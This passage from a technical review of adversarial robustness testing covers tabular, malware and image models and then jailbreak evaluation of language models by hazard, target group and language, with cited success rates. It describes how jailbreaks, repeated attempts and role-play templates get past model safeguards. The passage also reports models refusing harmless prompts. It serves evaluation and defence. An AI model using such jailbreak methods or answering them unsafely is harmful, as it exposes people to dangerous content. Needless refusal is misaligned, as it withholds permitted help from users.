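Categorical features need a list of permitted changes instead of a limit on distance. If a table codes "rents" as 1 and "owns" as 2, a value of 1.5 has no meaning. Many models use a separate column for each category, with a 1 for the category that applies and 0 for the rest, so an attack that changes the category has to change two columns to produce a valid record.

An attack should not change certain features, such as a patient's blood type or a customer's transaction history, two examples given by Mathov and colleagues. Attacks borrowed from image research may change them anyway, so the tester should check the adversarial examples for such changes. He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) did this for census records in *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, counting the adversarial examples that altered a person's race, sex or marital status.

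Features also have to agree with one another. Simonetto, Ghamizi and colleagues (2023), in *Constrained Adaptive Attacks*, give the example of a credit record in which the number of open accounts can't exceed the total number of accounts. They turn such a rule into a penalty,

$$\max(0,\ \text{open accounts} - \text{total accounts})$$

which is zero for a valid record and grows with the size of the violation. The attack then tries to fool the model while keeping the penalties at zero.

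These relations mean that a tester can't always change one feature alone. Body mass index depends on height and weight, so a tester who changes a patient's weight from 80 to 85 kg at a height of 1.80 m also has to raise the index from 24.7 to 26.2. It is best to attack or lock linked features together, because attacking them one at a time either produces impossible records or finds almost nothing.

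### Benchmarks for tabular models

The constrained adaptive attack of Simonetto and colleagues combines a form of PGD with a genetic algorithm, which needs no gradients. *Tabular Bench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) uses it to compare more than 200 deep-learning models on five datasets. Clean accuracy predicted robustness poorly. On a set of phishing addresses, TabTransformer and STG, both with standard training, had clean accuracies of 93.6% and 93.3% but robust accuracies of 8.9% and 58.0%.

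More recent work covers tabular foundation models, which are pretrained on many tables. A developer gives the model labelled rows together with the row to classify, usually without training it further. In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) attacked two of these models, TabPFNv2 and TabICL, and compared them with other models. The table shows accuracy before and after the attack.

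| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| RLN (neural network) | 68.1% → 0.0% | 94.4% → 10.6% | 77.5% → 60.9% |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |

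STG was the most robust of these models on all three datasets. It learns which features to ignore, so an attacker may have fewer useful ones. An all-but-one test could check this by showing whether attacks on the other models depend on features that STG ignores.

These figures cover only inputs from the positive class, so a model that always gave the positive answer would score 100% before and after the attack. They are also upper bounds, because a stronger attack could lower them. On the phishing data, TabICL's robust accuracy was 82.9% under the gradient attack alone but 20.2% once Djilani and colleagues added the genetic search. Increasing that search from 50 to 200 rounds more than halved the robust accuracy of both foundation models on this dataset, so the 100-round search used for the table probably missed some weaknesses.

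As a control, *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) compares its attack with random noise under the same ℓ∞ budget. On traffic from internet-connected devices, with a budget of 0.5 standard deviations, the attack overturned 64.7% of XGBoost's correct answers and the noise overturned 26.1%. On another set of network traffic, the attack on TabICL beat noise by 35.1 points at a budget of 0.05, but by only 0.6 points at 0.5, where almost any change to the features was enough to overturn a correct answer.

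The noise was uniform between −ε and ε, so its average size was half the budget. If the attack pushed most features to the limit, some of its advantage came from making larger changes. Choosing −ε or ε at random for each feature would be a fairer control. Repeating the comparison for each feature separately would help distinguish features that need a carefully chosen change from those where any change causes errors.

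We can't tell from any of these accuracy figures which features carry the vulnerability, because the attacks could change many features at once. Nassiri and colleagues allowed their attack to change every feature, and they note that it may have produced traffic that nobody could send.

### Valid and invalid attacks

Studies disagree about how ignoring the constraints affects test results. *Tabular Bench* concludes that it makes models look too robust, while Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, warn that it can make them look too vulnerable. Both can be right, depending on how the tester counts invalid examples. Constraints can only make an attacker's task harder, so counting invalid examples as successes exaggerates vulnerability. Discarding them exaggerates robustness, because a constraint-aware attack might have succeeded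 on the same inputs.

Silva and colleagues' results show both errors. They used 1,000 records to attack a network intrusion detector with four features. HopSkipJump, an attack designed for images, changed 81.8% of the predictions, but some values that should have been 0 or 1 reached 247,739. The rate fell to 0.12% when the researchers discounted unrealistic examples, and to 42.9% when they converted the results into valid records. A2PM, an attack that works within limits set for each feature, changed 89.2% of the predictions.

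The detector is therefore very vulnerable under these rules, although discounting the invalid examples made it look almost perfectly robust to HopSkipJump. Silva and colleagues also combine their measurements into a score from 0 to 100. The detector scored 65 when they averaged over the attacks suited to tabular data, but 13 when they used the most effective of these for each goal. The second score matters more because an attacker would choose the most effective attack.

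Even the 89.2% may be too high for real attacks. The rules ensured that each record had a valid protocol and connection state, but not that malicious traffic would still work as an attack after the change. Testing this requires generating the traffic and running it.

### Importance is not vulnerability

A feature is important if it strongly influences the model's answers over the usual range of inputs, and vulnerable if an attacker can change the answer by altering that feature within a realistic budget. In the credit example, all three features vary equally, so credit history is the most important, but it is the least vulnerable under the realistic budgets.

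Importance can still help an attacker decide where to start. *Boundary on the Table* (2025) ranks features by SHAP, an importance measure based on Shapley values, and reports attack success rates often above 95%. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* (2021) also chooses features by importance. On one dataset, changing a single feature lowered a logistic regression's recall, the share of positive cases it detects, from 84.9% to zero. The attack on a random forest changed 32 features. These results show that important features are often vulnerable if the attacker is free to change them, but the ranking doesn't account for how hard they are to change.

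Some attacks deliberately avoid important features. Djilani and colleagues describe one, LowProFool, that concentrates its changes on features domain experts consider less important. People reviewing the records are then less likely to notice the changes, and the attack may rely on a feature that nobody thought worth checking.

Unimportant features can also add to the vulnerability in other ways. *On the Impact of Feature Reduction Techniques on Adversarial Attacks* (2026) reports that selecting features by either of two importance measures improved robustness more consistently than the other methods tested. This evidence is only indirect, because two of the three kinds of attack tampered with the training data.

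If an important feature is removed before the test, the test can't measure how vulnerable the model is to changes in it. Nassiri and colleagues found that a single measure of packet timing in their device data could separate malicious from ordinary traffic with 98.9% accuracy. They removed it because it might be a shortcut, which is reasonable for comparing models. But if a deployed detector used that feature, the tester would need to know whether an attacker could disguise malicious traffic just by changing the delay between packets.

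*Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) concludes that vulnerability is concentrated in the features that most influence the model. Its attacks may have been too weak to establish this, because PGD often did less damage than a one-step attack, and a well-tuned PGD attack should normally do at least as much. The paper attributes PGD's weaker results to the way it keeps its small steps within the perturbation limits.

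### Evenly spread weights

If an attacker can change only a few features, a model that relies slightly on many features should be harder to fool than one that relies heavily on a few. Researchers have tested this idea on Drebin, an Android malware detector with more than a million yes-or-no features, such as whether an app can send text messages. Removing a feature might break the malware, but an attacker can usually add permissions or unused code without changing what the malware does.

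Drebin is linear, so each added feature changes the score by that feature's weight. Suppose a malicious app scores 1 and the detector flags any score of at least 0. If two harmless-looking features have weights of −0.7 and −0.5, adding both lowers the score to −0.2 and the app escapes detection. If the developer limits every weight to between −0.25 and 0.25, the attacker has to add at least five features.

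Demontis and colleagues tested a detector with such a limit, called Sec-SVM, in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017). Against an attacker who knew everything about the model, Sec-SVM's detection rate fell to 60% after fifteen feature changes, compared with two for the original detector.

Melis, Scalas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?*, asked whether evenness also goes with robustness in other models. They used five classifiers and two large collections of apps. For each app, they calculated how much every feature contributed to the answer, $r_i$, and then how evenly the contributions were spread. One of their two measures is

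$$\mathcal{E}_2 = \frac{1}{m}\,\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{m} |r_i|}{\max_i |r_i|}$$

where $m$ is the number of features considered. It equals 1 if all contributions are the same size and $1/m$ if only one is nonzero. Applied to the weights of the credit model, it gives 1.6 / (3 × 0.8) = 0.67.

Melis and colleagues found a strong connection between evenness and robustness when they measured a feature's contribution as the gradient times the feature's value. The gradient alone was unreliable. A linear classifier's gradient is the same for every app, so it can't explain why one app is harder to disguise than another.

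The examples suggest that evenness is better for comparing models on the same app than for comparing apps. For one malicious app, evenness was 0.26 with an ordinary nonlinear classifier, and the attacker had to add 31 features. With Sec-SVM, evenness was 0.53 and the attacker had to add 39. For another app, Sec-SVM's evenness was higher, at 0.66, but 31 additions were enough. The number of additions needed also depends on how far the app's score is from the threshold.

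The measure also leaves out the features that the attacker adds. These are absent from the app, so their value is zero, and multiplying it by the gradient gives a contribution of zero. The connection presumably holds because a model that spreads its weights evenly over the features in an app tends to do the same for absent ones. A direct test would calculate how much adding each absent feature could lower the score.

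Spreading weight evenly across features helps against some attackers but not others. An attacker who can change one feature by 1 can shift the score of a linear model with weights (1, 0, 0, 0) by up to 1, but can shift the score of a model with weights (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) by only 0.5. If the attacker can instead change every feature by 0.5, the first model's score can shift by up to 0.5 and the second's by up to 1. Even weights are therefore a sensible goal for malware detectors when the attacker can make only a few changes, but they can make a model easier to fool with many small changes, as in an ℓ∞ attack on an image.

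### Robust and non-robust features in images

A single pixel rarely means much by itself, so researchers usually define the features of an image more broadly. Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number. For two classes labelled $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

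$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] > 0$$

It is robust if it remains useful after the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)\right] > 0$$

A non-robust feature helps the model classify ordinary images, but an attacker can make it indicate the wrong class.

Suppose a feature $f$ measures a faint checkerboard pattern by averaging all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, half of them with a minus sign. Its average is 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can shift it by about 0.031, which is enough to reverse its sign. Suppose a similar feature compares the brightness of the top and bottom halves and averages 0.1 and −0.1 in the two classes. The same attack can only bring these averages to about 0.069 and −0.069, so this feature is robust at 8/255, though it would not be at 32/255.

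Attacking one pixel at a time would miss the weakness in the checkerboard feature, because changing a single value by its whole range shifts the average by only 1/3,072, or about 0.0003. Both features also depend on the same pixels, so no list of vulnerable pixels could separate the robust feature from the non-robust one.

Ilyas and colleagues also showed that non-robust features carry information about the classes. They perturbed training images until a network assigned them to another class, then relabeled them as that class. The new labels looked wrong to a person, but a new network trained only on these images still classified many ordinary test images correctly, so the perturbations must have contained patterns that also help predict the class in ordinary images.

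A tester can apply the three procedures to images by attacking larger parts, such as the background, one colour channel, or the fine detail. If an attack that changes only the background succeeds, the model depends on more than the object. The parts should contain similar numbers of pixels, because under an ℓ∞ budget a larger area makes it easier for the attacker to change the model's answer.

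## Testing language models by hazard, target group and language

For a language model, the segments are usually hazard categories such as violent crime, the groups of people that harmful prompts target, or the languages that users write in. The tester takes a request that the model should refuse, perturbs it by rewriting it in a way that may get past the model's safeguards (a jailbreak), and checks whether the response is unsafe.

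Much of the method for image classifiers doesn't work for language models. Text has no natural ε, because the distance between two texts is a poor guide to how much their meanings differ. A paraphrase can replace every word and leave the request the same, while adding "not" can reverse it. Testers therefore limit the attacker's attempts or computing power instead of the size of the change. There is also no correct label to compare the response with, so a judge, usually another language model, has to decide whether the response is unsafe, and judges make mistakes. A language model can also respond differently to the same prompt, so an attack that fails once may succeed on the next attempt.

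### Attempts as the budget

If a single attempt succeeds on prompt $i$ with probability $p_i$, the expected share of $n$ prompts on which at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds is

$$S(K) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1 - (1-p_i)^K\right]$$

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) criticise a published comparison of two attacks on a Llama 2 model. The newer attack had a success rate of 89% and the older one 31%, but the newer attack could use the best of 392 responses to each prompt, while the older one got only one. They calculate that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt would succeed at least once in 392 attempts 98% of the time.

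They also sent 160 unmodified prompts to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with settings that made its responses very random. At least one response was unsafe for 83% of the prompts. The strongest of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study, which also allowed about 50 attempts, had reached 88% on the same model. The two studies used different judges, but much of the jailbreak's success may have come from the number of attempts.

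The number of attempts can also change which category looks weakest. Suppose every prompt in category A has a 10% chance of success per attempt, while in category B a fifth of the prompts always succeed and the rest never do. After one attempt, B looks weaker, with a success rate of 20% against 10% for A. After ten attempts, A's rate has risen to 65% and B's is still 20%. This is the same problem as crossing robustness curves. A tester who saves the result of every attempt can plot the whole curve for each category.

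### Compute as the budget

Counting attempts ignores differences in how much computation each one takes. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the attacker's effort in computation. Each step of the gradient-based attack it used runs the target model on 128 candidate prompts, whereas an attack based on fixed templates needs only one response per step. The paper plots the attack success rate against the average computation used per prompt, and reports how much computation is needed to reach a 50% success rate.

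The table compares Qwen3-4B with a version that had extra safety training, on 200 harmful requests with up to ten steps each. A TFLOP is a trillion arithmetic operations.

| Attack | Success rate, original | Success rate, safety-trained | TFLOPs to reach 50%, original | TFLOPs to reach 50%, safety-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% | never reached | 189 |
| Another model rewrites the prompt | 98% | 75% | 31 | 45 |
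| Fixed templates | 86% | 83% | 21 | 25 |

The safety-trained version was harder to break with two of the attacks and much easier to break with the third. Ehghaghi and colleagues also report that the effort an attack required varied by up to about five times between harm categories within one model. They conclude that safety training raised the overall effort required but left some categories disproportionately easy to attack, although the first row shows that the overall effort didn't rise for every attack.

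The absolute compute figures are doubtful. The paper's formula includes the judge's computation in every attempt, about 29 TFLOPs at the sizes the paper gives, yet both template figures are lower than that. Comparisons between models under the same attack are probably more reliable.

### The MLCommons benchmark

The most detailed recent results by hazard come from Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, which the industry consortium MLCommons released that October. They tested eight open-weight systems, whose parameters anyone can download, on eleven hazards with 24 prompts each. Every system received each prompt in its original form (the baseline) and in rewritten versions based on known jailbreaks. The results cover eleven jailbreaks, because the judge couldn't handle a twelfth.

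The main measure is the resilience gap, the fall in the share of safe responses between the baseline and the attack:

$$\mathrm{RG} = N_{\text{baseline}} - N_{\text{attack}}$$

where $N$ is the share of responses that the judge considers safe. Across all systems and hazards, the share of unsafe responses rose from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The counts in the table follow from the percentages, since 24 prompts and eight systems give 192 baseline responses per hazard.

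| Hazard | Unsafe at baseline | Count out of 192 | Unsafe under attack | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent Crimes | 1.56% | 3 | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate Weapons | 3.65% | 7 | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Non-Violent Crimes | 8.85% | 17 | 20.45% | 11.59 |
| Sex-Related Crimes | 7.29% | 14 | 16.87% | 9.58 |
| Child Sexual Exploitation | 5.21% | 10 | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Intellectual Property | 14.06% | 27 | 22.66% | 8.60 |
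| Defamation | 11.46% | 22 | 19.74% | 8.29 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 34 | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Privacy | 17.71% | 34 | 20.60% | 2.89 |
| Suicide & Self-Harm | 14.06% | 27 | 16.05% | 1.99 |
| Sexual Content | 20.31% | 39 | 17.67% | −2.64 |

#### Absolute rate or gap

Violent Crimes has the largest gap but ranks ninth of eleven by unsafe rate under attack. Hate ranks second by that rate and eighth by gap. The rankings differ because the rates under attack lie within 8 points of one another, while the baseline rates span almost 19 points. The gap therefore depends mostly on the baseline rate, with which it has a correlation of −0.91.

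An operator needs the rate of unsafe responses under attack to judge the risk, and the gap between that rate and the rate without an attack to choose a repair. Robust accuracy and attack success rate serve the same two purposes for images. Most of the unsafe responses on hate would probably occur without a jailbreak, so better ordinary safety training might help most there. On violent crime, the systems almost always refuse the plain request, so the unsafe responses come mainly from jailbreaks.

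A well-run attack on an image classifier can't produce a negative gap, because the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. In this benchmark, the rewritten prompt replaces the original and can make an unsafe response less likely. The system may fail to interpret the new prompt, or it may detect the jailbreak and refuse. An attacker could still send the original prompt, so the lower figure for Sexual Content doesn't mean that attackers make the systems safer.

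The rates under attack are also averages over the eleven jailbreaks, whereas AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if every attack on it fails. The most effective type, role-play and templates, produced unsafe responses 35.7% of the time, and several others did so between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. An attacker who could try all eleven would therefore succeed much more often than 18.65% of the time, and the hazards might rank differently.

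#### What 24 prompts can show

The baseline of 1.56% for Violent Crimes comes from three unsafe responses out of 192. Treating the responses as independent would give a 95% interval of about 0.5% to 4.5%, but they come from only 24 prompts, and a prompt that draws an unsafe response from one system is more likely to draw one from another. Replacing one prompt that every system refused with one that every system answered unsafely would have raised the baseline to 11 of 192, or 5.7%. The gaps for Violent Crimes and Indiscriminate Weapons differ by 0.91 points, less than the effect of two baseline responses. The data are therefore insufficient to determine which gap is larger, though both gaps are clearly far larger than the one for Sexual Content.

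The prompts also aren't a random sample of each hazard, so the baselines don't estimate how often systems fail on typical requests about it. Maple and colleagues first ran about 12,000 prompts on 12 systems and kept those that drew an unsafe response from at least two. For each hazard, they then shortlisted the 75 prompts that the most systems had answered safely, and two reviewers chose the final 24. Every violent-crime prompt had therefore drawn unsafe responses from at least 17% of the screening systems, compared with an unsafe rate of 1.56% in the benchmark itself. The rates may differ because the screening systems were weaker, or because some of their unsafe responses were due to chance or to errors by the judge.

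Averaging over the eight systems also hides differences between them. The three smaller systems, with up to 31 billion parameters, had an average gap of about 21 points, so the five larger ones, three of which had negative gaps, must have averaged about zero. The hazard gaps therefore mainly reflect the smaller systems, and a larger system could be weakest on a different hazard.

MLCommons hasn't published hazard results for individual systems. It adopted a member organisation's suggestion to release such sensitive figures only with margins of error, and it can't yet calculate margins that include the judge's mistakes.

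#### Errors by the judge

The judge was a group of language models that rated how far a response treated the harmful behaviour as acceptable and how much practical help it gave. Maple and colleagues compared the judge's labels with human labels for 859 responses. The judge labelled 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe.

These error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. If they did, even a system that gave only safe responses would have a measured unsafe rate of 37.9%, but the highest rate for any hazard is 22.66%. On the plain violent-crime prompts, the judge flagged only three responses, so it can't have wrongly flagged more than about 1.6% of the safe ones. The labelled responses probably included more borderline cases, since they came from jailbreaks and few were likely plain refusals.

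The judge may make more mistakes on responses to jailbreaks, which would distort the resilience gap. Suppose 5% of responses are truly unsafe both with and without an attack, and the judge catches 83.6% of them each time. If it wrongly flags 2% of safe responses at baseline and 12% under attack, the measured rate rises from 6.1% to 15.6%, a resilience gap of 9.5 points, even though the attack didn't change the true rate.

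Maple and colleagues say that the judge's errors may vary by hazard, but they don't report them for each hazard. The human-labelled responses came from only 15 original prompts, one or two per hazard on average, which is too few to estimate an error rate for each. The labels are also uncertain. Nine people agreed well on the final verdict for a first set of 40 responses (0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement), but only one person labelled the other 819.

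### When attack success rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. The first, conceptual coherence, requires the underlying quantities to be comparable. Comparing a best-of-392 success rate with a single-response one fails this condition, even if both rates are accurate. The second, measurement validity, requires the rates to measure those quantities accurately.

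They discuss comparisons between systems and between attacks, but the same conditions apply to comparisons between hazard categories within one model. The conditions are harder to meet for categories because the tester has to change the prompts, and often the definition of success, both of which can stay the same when comparing two models.

#### Definitions of success

In the MLCommons benchmark, a response on most hazards counts as unsafe if it endorses the harmful behaviour or gives specific help with it. For Privacy and Sexual Content, only the test for specific help applies. For child sexual exploitation, an otherwise unsafe response still counts as unsafe when it is part of a story. Hateful or defamatory text is itself the harm, so it can count as unsafe without containing any instructions.

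These differences are sensible, but they mean that the same rate on two hazards, such as 17% on weapons and 17% on copyright, represents different kinds of failure. To decide which category needs attention first, the operator has to weight each rate by the harm a failure would cause, as in the expected-cost formula at the start.

#### Prompts that aren't harmful

A model can also look weak in a category because the prompts there ask for little that it should refuse. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful prompts in 16 categories. One prompt under Adult Content asks how adult websites charge subscribers, which breaks no reasonable usage policy. They considered one of the ten prompts under Political Activities a clear violation if answered, seven borderline and two clearly harmless. The study that introduced the prompts had reported a success rate of over 80% in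 that category, mostly on prompts that a model could arguably answer.

The tester can check for this by asking people to rate the prompts without seeing the model's responses. A high success rate on unmodified prompts is a warning sign, although it can also mean that the model really is unsafe.

#### Judge error by category

If $\alpha_k$ is the true success rate in category $k$, the rate that the tester can expect to measure is

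$$\mathbb{E}[A_k] = \mathrm{TPR}_k\,\alpha_k + \mathrm{FPR}_k\,(1-\alpha_k)$$

where $\mathrm{TPR}_k$ is the share of unsafe responses that the judge catches and $\mathrm{FPR}_k$ is the share of safe ones that it wrongly flags. Equal overall accuracy isn't enough. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the expected rates are 46% and 60%. This happens if the judge catches 76% of unsafe responses and wrongly flags 16% of safe ones for the first system, and the figures for the second are 90% and 30%. Two categories within one model could differ in the same way.

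If the tester knows the error rates for each category, solving the equation for $\alpha_k$ gives a corrected figure:

$$\hat{\alpha}_k = \frac{A_k - \mathrm{FPR}_k}{\mathrm{TPR}_k - \mathrm{FPR}_k}$$

Suppose two categories both have a measured unsafe rate of 20%, and the judge catches 85% of unsafe responses in each. If it wrongly flags 5% of safe responses in the first category and 15% in the second, the corrected rates are 19% and 7%. A negative corrected rate shows that the error rates don't fit the data. For example, applying the overall MLCommons error rates to the overall measured rate of 18.65% gives −42%.

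To estimate a false-positive rate of about 10% to within 5 points, people need to label about 140 safe responses per hazard category, or more than 1,500 for eleven categories. They also need to label enough unsafe responses, which are harder to find in categories where the model rarely fails.

### Target groups

A single category such as "hate" can hide differences between the groups that harmful prompts target. In *Safety Is Not Universal*, Brito, Rios and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 43,961 jailbreak prompts aimed at 16 groups, in English and Portuguese. Each group had about 2,000 prompts in each language in which it was tested. Within a single model, the share of attacks that failed differed by up to 42 percentage points between groups.

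In English, the models resisted attacks on Black people 12.3 points more often than average, and attacks on disabled people 8.1 points less often. The differences were smaller in Portuguese, at +4.9 and −4.1 points. Sampling error can't explain most of this, because the widest 95% interval for any group and model was ±2.5 points.

Brito and colleagues conclude that larger models protect groups less equally. The 1.7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-3 resisted 2% of attacks, with a standard deviation of 0.4 points across groups, while the 32-billion version resisted 16%, with a standard deviation of 6.2 points. But resistance can't vary much between groups when a model fails almost every time. The larger model resisted 7% of attacks on people with mental disabilities and 8% on people with physical disabilities, both well above the smaller model's average. These groups gained less than the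 others, but they were probably no less protected than with the smaller model.

The attacks also differed between groups. They used the same kinds of jailbreak and similar scenarios, but each began with a different piece of hate speech, which may have been more blatant for some groups. A better test would change only the group named in each prompt and leave out prompts that no longer make sense after the change. Every prompt would then have a match for the other group, so the tester could compare the two groups with McNemar's test.

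A model may also resist attacks on a group only because it refuses most prompts that mention that group. Brito and colleagues included no harmless prompts, so their results can't show whether this happened.

#### Adjusting for toxic and benign prompts

*The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models and found practically no correlation (−0.03) between how often a model refused harmless prompts and how often it gave unsafe responses to toxic ones. A high refusal rate on harmless prompts therefore isn't evidence of safety. One model, Airavata, refused 41% of the harmless prompts in one benchmark and still gave unsafe responses to 12% of the toxic ones.

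Models refuse toxic prompts more often than harmless ones, so Al Hasan and Biswas standardized each group's refusal rate as described earlier, using toxic and benign prompts as the two classes. The difference between the observed and adjusted rates comes from the mix of prompts. It was small in ToxiGen, a collection of about 251,000 statements concerning 13 groups, about half of them toxic. The largest difference in their table is 1.16 points, for prompts about physical disability in Llama-3-8B. (The text mentions 2.16 points for another model, Teuken, but its largest difference in the table is 0.88.) The table's caption wrongly describes a positive difference as overprotection of the group, when it reflects only the prompt mix.

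The adjustment applies only to refusals. The rate of unsafe responses needs no such correction, because it already leaves out the harmless prompts.

Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that models protect disabled people less than racial and religious groups, but their figures don't support this for most models. Only Airavata clearly did worst on a disability group. It gave unsafe responses to 9.0% of the toxic prompts about mental disability, compared with 4.2% overall. DeepSeek-R1-7B had its lowest rate of unsafe responses on those prompts. Brito and colleagues provide better evidence of a weakness because they found lower resistance on disability in both languages, although this was under jailbreaks rather than plain prompts.

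Most of the differences between groups in this study are also too small to persist when a different judge scores the responses. Two judges agreed almost perfectly on how often models refused harmless prompts (a correlation of 0.99), but much less on how often they responded unsafely to toxic ones (0.36). For Llama-3.1-8B, one judge put the rate of unsafe responses at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. That gap is far larger than the differences between groups, whose rates ranged only from 0.04% to 0.20% under the first judge.

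### Languages and taxonomies

Translation can act as a perturbation, because it changes every word while keeping the request the same. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models on 200 harmful English prompts, on translations into up to 60 languages, and on versions that refer to local people, organisations or events. The table shows the share of prompts that drew an unsafe response from each of four of the models.

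| Model | English original | Translated | Localized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

Olmo failed on none of the 200 English prompts, so an English-only test would rank it as the safest of the four models, but it had the highest failure rate on translated prompts. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the English result suggests a true failure rate of at most about 1.5%. Llama showed the reverse pattern.

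Translation may not account for the whole change, because the translated prompts also replace some of the terms in the English originals. English prompts with the same replacements would be a fairer baseline.

Localized prompts had a lower average success rate than translated ones for seven of the eight models. Neuwinger and colleagues point out that the localized prompts still exposed some failures that the translated ones missed, so both are worth testing. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels they checked but only 65% of the "benign" ones. The prompts are therefore more reliable for measuring unsafe responses than unnecessary refusals.

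Which segments a test finds weak also depends on how it classifies the prompts. Neuwinger and colleagues used two datasets that didn't share a detailed set of categories, so they relabelled the prompts with a third taxonomy, LinguaSafe, which gives each prompt a broad class and a narrower one. Maple and colleagues note that most benchmarks define their own hazards, so results by hazard don't transfer between them.

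The MLCommons figures show how much the choice of categories can matter. A taxonomy with a single category for everything sexual might combine Sex-Related Crimes and Sexual Content. The merged category would show a gap of about 3.5 points, hiding a rise of 9.6 points in one and a fall of 2.6 in the other. A tester who keeps the individual prompts and responses can regroup the results under a second taxonomy without running the attack again. A weakness that appears under only one taxonomy probably needs a more precise description.

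### What a red-team result can prove

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before others do. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how much a result should change someone's belief about a model. Suppose the model's true rate of unsafe responses in a category is either $p_1$ or a lower value $p_0$. If no response to $n$ independent prompts is unsafe, the odds in favour of the higher rate change by a factor of

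$$\Lambda = \left(\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}\right)^n$$

If the true rate of unsafe responses is either 1% or 0.5%, finding none in 520 prompts cuts the odds that it is the higher rate to about a fourteenth of what they were. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result cuts those odds only to 77% of what they were. A single unsafe response would then be stronger evidence than none, raising the odds by a factor of 1.54.

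A hazard category with 24 prompts is much too small to distinguish between low failure rates. If the two candidate rates are 1% and 0.5%, seeing no failures in 24 prompts reduces the odds of the higher rate only to 89% of their previous value. Reducing them to a tenth takes 458 prompts without a failure, or about 4,600 if the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%. A large test set may therefore provide good evidence about common failures in every category but almost none about rare ones, which could be the most serious.

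The calculation assumes independent trials. Kaur points out that an expert who sends a hundred prompts, each based on the previous response, has run only one trial. A similar confusion arises when a developer samples several responses per prompt. She cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports that 4 of 328 prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, so readers can calculate the share of prompts (1.2%) but not the share of responses from the published figures.

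Kaur also argues that how informative a test is depends on how much more often it finds a failure in an unsafe model than in a safe one, not just on a high attack success rate. If a procedure reports a failure in 90% of campaigns against unsafe models and 10% against safe ones, one campaign with no reported failure cuts the odds that the model is unsafe to a ninth of their previous value. If the figures are 90% and 85%, perhaps because the judge flags many safe responses, one such campaign cuts the odds only to two thirds, and five are weaker evidence than one with the first procedure. These rates are illustrative, and the rate for safe models is especially hard to estimate because it requires a model that is known to be safe.

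A control for a segmented test runs the same attacks on a model known to be vulnerable in each category. Suppose the attacks succeed on 90% of that model's hate prompts but only 5% of its privacy prompts. If they fail on every prompt in both categories when run on the model under test, that is good evidence of resistance on hate but weak evidence on privacy, where the attacks might have failed anyway. Kaur found that developers almost never report such a control.

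## Strengthening a weak class and testing again

A developer who knows that a class is weak can change how the model learns it. Most methods build on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises differences between the model's predictions on a clean image and on its perturbed version. They adjust the weight of each class in the loss, the strength of the attack during training, the training labels, or the penalty for confusing particular classes.

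### Class weights and attack strength

Fair Robust Learning (FRL), which Xu and colleagues introduced in 2020, further trains an adversarially trained model. If the error on a class exceeds the average by more than a set tolerance, FRL gives that class more weight in the loss. It can also attack the class's training images with a larger perturbation budget, which pushes the decision boundary farther from them.

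CFA, from 2023, also sets the strength of the training attack for each class, and it averages the model's parameters during training. Lee and colleagues describe it as regularizing easy classes more strongly than hard ones, so CFA and FRL can adjust classes in opposite directions. Either direction may help. When Lee and colleagues trained models on birds and cats alone, the class trained with the larger attack budget did better, both with and without an attack at test time. But the CFA experiments showed that too large a budget can harm a class that is already hard to classify.

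Choosing the weights by hand is difficult. *WAT* (Li and Liu, 2023) varied the weight of the weakest CIFAR-10 class and divided the rest equally among the other nine. Raising the weight from 0.05 to 0.15 improved worst-class robust accuracy by 23.1 points and lowered the average by only 0.09. Much of this gain probably came from undoing the low starting weight, since equal weighting would give each class 0.1. Raising the weight to 0.25 lowered both accuracies, perhaps because another class had become the weakest.

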